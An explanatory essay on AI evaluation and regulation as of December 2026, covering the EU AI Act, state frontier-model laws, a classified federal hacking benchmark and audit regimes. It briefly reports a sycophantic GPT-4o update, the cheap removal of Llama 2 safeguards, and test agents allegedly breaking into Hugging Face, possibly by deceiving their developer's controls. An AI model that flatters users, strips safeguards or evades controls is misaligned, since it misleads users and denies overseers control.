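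In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in a Yale law journal, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that AI evaluation has a political problem that better measurement would not solve. A technical standard gets its authority from the process by which experts and people with a stake in the outcome agree on it. In other industries, evaluators test products against a standard that has already been agreed. In AI, Abdu and Jacobs argue, companies and governments talk about evaluations as if they were standards, although often nobody has agreed on what the tests should require. A company can write its own test or pick a favourable one from many, and present the score as evidence of its expertise in safety.

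This criticism fits companies' marketing better than UK AISI, which has said plainly that its results do not certify anything. Agreement also does not guarantee a good standard, since committees in older industries have left out serious hazards. Abdu and Jacobs do not claim that a formal process would be enough, but they want policymakers to settle what a system should achieve, with the people it affects, before anyone designs the test. That would at least make it harder for a developer to choose the goal after seeing the score.

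In a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticised AI developers for confusing whether a system does what they intended with whether it is safe. She argued that a safety assessment has to begin with a defined setting for the system's use. In 2025, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means replacing the established terms and methods of safety engineering with vague ones that are easier to satisfy. Their paper is mainly about military AI, where they fear that companies are deciding how much risk to life is acceptable when the public should decide.

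Some developers have since adopted more of the older methods, and OpenAI now requires safety cases, but Khlaaf's objection still applies to many published results. Suppose a company reports under the heading "safety" that its model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests. A safety engineer would want to know how many such requests people send, what they can do with the answers, and how much harm is tolerable. If the model receives 10,000 of these requests a day, it answers 100 of them. The refusal rate doesn't show whether those answers are harmless or could help someone kill people.

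## What an AI developer gains from passing and what it still owes

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union gives the developer of a general-purpose AI model an official finding that the model is safe. Most of the rules require developers to write a plan for managing the most severe risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. A developer that does this avoids a fine but usually gains little protection in a lawsuit over an injury.

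### Europe's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act of 2024 offers the most valuable legal benefit for meeting a standard. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system following a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An official who doubted a hiring system's accuracy would then have to show that it fell short.

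Applying listed standards can also determine who assesses a system. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products. The developer of a system that identifies people by their faces must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has applied the listed standards in full.

Authorities can still act against a dangerous system despite the presumption. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people, it must require the company to deal with the risk. US regulators have a similar power over aircraft and cars.

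The standards are late. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but no draft reached public comment until that October, when one on quality management did. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement spares companies from complying before they know what the standards require. If the standards are late again, companies will have to prove compliance without the presumption of conformity.

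The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to evaluate them, reduce any risks to society at large, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Until a listed standard covers these duties, a developer can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Following the code makes it easier to satisfy the Commission, but it does not give a developer the presumption of compliance that following a listed standard would.

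### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the main laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

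Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law sets no passing score and requires no outside test. If the developer departs from the framework it wrote, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises specific tests on specific dates is therefore easier to catch in a violation than one that promises only to take appropriate measures.

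*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach as a way to produce evidence for later laws while companies still have most of the expertise. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, but a developer that truthfully reports complying with SB 53 has told its customers little about the model.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and resemble California's law. New York uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California but exempts academic institutions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules.

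The states differ more on incident reports. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois also gives 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). This leaves less room for delay than the FAA's rule for aircraft makers, whose deadline starts only when the company itself finds that a failure happened. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

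The public will learn little from California's incident reports, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the state will publish only an annual summary that does not identify the companies. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records will not be able to look up that model's incidents, although it can look up the recalls of an infusion pump.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Large developers must hire an auditor every year from January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the duty begins, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act,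 with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's requirements for its framework. This is mainly an audit of process, so a company that ran every test it promised could pass even if the tests were poor. The auditor should still catch a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it. California is likely to learn of that only from a whistleblower or after an incident.

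### What developers may say about safety

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added that exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million before the bill passed. New York and Illinois have similar bans.

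The ban would apply to a company that announced its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon after its own tests had shown that it could. It is less useful against a true statement that people misread. A company could accurately advertise that its model "complies with California's AI safety law" if it had published a framework, followed it and disclosed the results, even if the results were alarming. The FDA prohibits presenting a clearance as an approval, but SB 53 has no similar rule about claims of compliance with its own requirements.

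A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would respond to the law by avoiding any discussion of catastrophic risk. The good-faith exemption reduces that danger, and large developers have to publish their assessments anyway. Their executives may still become more guarded in interviews, which would be a loss if those executives are worried about their own models.

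Claims about other kinds of safety come under ordinary advertising law. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. In NIST tests, the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best. The Commission could check the claim against independent, public test results, which do not exist for many claims about AI safety.

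### A classified federal benchmark

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directs several federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark, which the public cannot see, of how well frontier models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models exceed a threshold and become "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a licensing requirement.

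The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model below the threshold has not passed a safety test. The order does not protect developers from lawsuits or set rules for how they advertise their participation. If a company announced that the government had examined its model, customers could not find out what the examiners had tested or found.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 9 September, a coalition urged the president to release the framework in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

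Critics also object that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

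Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Hickok accepts that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test. These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but the government could still publish which abilities it tests and what a designation means. The FAA also wrote the standards it applies, but they are public, so foreign authorities could identify what it had missed on the 737 MAX.

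The White House later turned to private auditors. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire the auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, so they will help write the criteria for their own audits.

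### Protection from lawsuits for audited developers

Some legislators and companies want audits to give developers more legal protection. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in March 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The defence would have depended only on whether the product was certified at the time of the injury.

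Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for managing risk predictably without heavy-handed regulation, but warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify. Developers also have little reason to volunteer for an audit without something in return, such as this defence, because an audit costs money and may produce documents that an injured person can later use in court. Private certifiers might also update their criteria in months, whereas the FAA took decades to revise its rule on hidden faults.

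The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the original bill, explains the case against immunity. The threat of liability encourages companies to take care, and immunity weakens that incentive while leaving injured people to bear the cost. The analysis also found weak controls on the certifiers. They would have audited their own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not have modified their plans. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers, which seldom agree about liability, both opposed the bill.

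The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation after a certified model caused significant harm. But the people it injured would still have faced the defence, because the model was certified at the time. A careless developer would also have kept its protection, since carelessness is not intentional misconduct. No existing review of a general-purpose model is deep enough to justify the protection that US courts give makers of medical devices with full premarket approval.

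Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and the law does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. A state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The companies they assess may pay them, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

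The final version is close to the ordinary American rule on compliance, so it may not persuade many developers to volunteer. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the exact meaning is unclear. The clause refers to an audit that somebody "performed" and does not require a good result, so a developer could cite an audit that found serious faults, though the injured person's lawyer would ask what the company did about them.

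A companion law, AB 1405, will make AI auditors register with the state and display their registration number in advertisements. The number will help customers check that an auditor is registered, but it may also look like official approval, as FDA registration numbers did when mask sellers displayed them.

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models. The bill has not become law.

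### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | What needs a test or audit | What a pass gives | What the developer may say | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The system, by its developer or a notified body | Access to the EU market, and a presumption of conformity if it follows a listed standard | May use the CE mark; consumer law bans misleading claims | Monitor the system, report serious incidents, correct or withdraw a dangerous system |
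| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model, by its developer | Evidence of compliance, if the developer follows the code of practice | Consumer law bans misleading claims | Keep assessing risks and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, under the developer's own framework | No penalty | Nothing materially misleading about catastrophic risk | Report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
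| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | No penalty | Much as in California | Report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much as in California, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | No penalty | Much as in California | Report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | No legal protection | No rule in the order | None in the order |
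| California SB 813 (voluntary) | The developer's controls or its AI system, by an outside auditor | Evidence that a court may consider | No claim of state endorsement | None in the act |

### Levels of assurance

An audit can be a week of reading documents or a year of inspections, and a customer who hears only that a company "passed an audit" cannot tell which. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier 2026 version of SB 813 would have created two grades of standard: "minimum compliance" for meeting California law and "advanced safety" for substantially exceeding it. Buyers could have seen from the names that legal compliance is only a minimum. But companies would have advertised an "advanced safety" grade, and many buyers would have taken it as a promise of safety.

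In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose grading the audit instead of the company. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues regard as roughly the best of current practice, auditors have limited time and access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Because the levels measure how thoroughly the auditors investigated, an audit could reach a high level and still conclude that the model is dangerous. Buyers could easily mistake the level for a safety score, like a car's star rating.

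Accountants already use different wording for different amounts of work. After a limited review, an accountant typically reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that a company's statement is materially wrong. After a fuller examination, the accountant gives an opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. Even that opinion gives only "reasonable assurance", which auditing standards define as high but not absolute.

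An AI auditor could use the same two forms to report whether a developer followed its framework, but a buyer could not learn from either how safe the model is. AB 1405's requirement that audit reports state their scope and limitations is therefore useful. Specific limitations would help readers most. For example, the auditor could state that it examined the June version with its safeguards on and did not study how employees use the model inside the company.

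### Updates, released weights and untraceable harm

An audit or test can go out of date within weeks because developers change their models often. SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and lets large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial. But small updates can matter too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It had done well in the company's tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

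OpenAI could do that because the model ran on computers it controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot delete the old copies or find out who has them. Carmakers struggle to get owners to bring in recalled cars, but they have registration records. A government-verified "kill switch", which Newsom asked experts to consider in September 2026, would have the same difficulty with copies on private computers.

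People can also remove the safeguards from published weights. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while largely preserving its abilities. European guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing safeguards for $200 uses far less than that, so the duties stay with the original developer, which cannot undo the change. The EU can order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but for published weights this can only stop further downloads from the developer itself. A safety assessment made before weights are released therefore has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards and that nobody can correct a mistake later.

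Incident reporting works only if somebody connects the harm to the model. If a model leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary and the patient dies, the hospital may blame the doctor. A hacker may use three models in one attack, and a developer that published its model's weights has no record of what users asked. The definitions in the state laws leave out more cases. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time over a year, SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because no single incident killed more than 50 people and bad medical advice is not among the dangers the law lists. Takata's airbags also killed people one at a time, and regulators were slow to recognise the pattern.

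### California's suit against OpenAI

Ordinary law can cover some of what these statutes leave out. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

SB 53 is a poor fit for this incident. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody has reported any of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and thereby shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents' conduct counted as deception. Newsom's September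 order asked experts whether reporting duties should extend to loss-of-control events more generally, which would remove much of this doubt.

SB 53 preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so its limit of $1 million per violation does not cap what a court can award on other grounds. The suit also concerns an evaluation that was still under way, so the question of passing had not yet arisen. The court has not decided the case, but it could find that OpenAI should have isolated its agents better even if the company fully followed its own safety framework.
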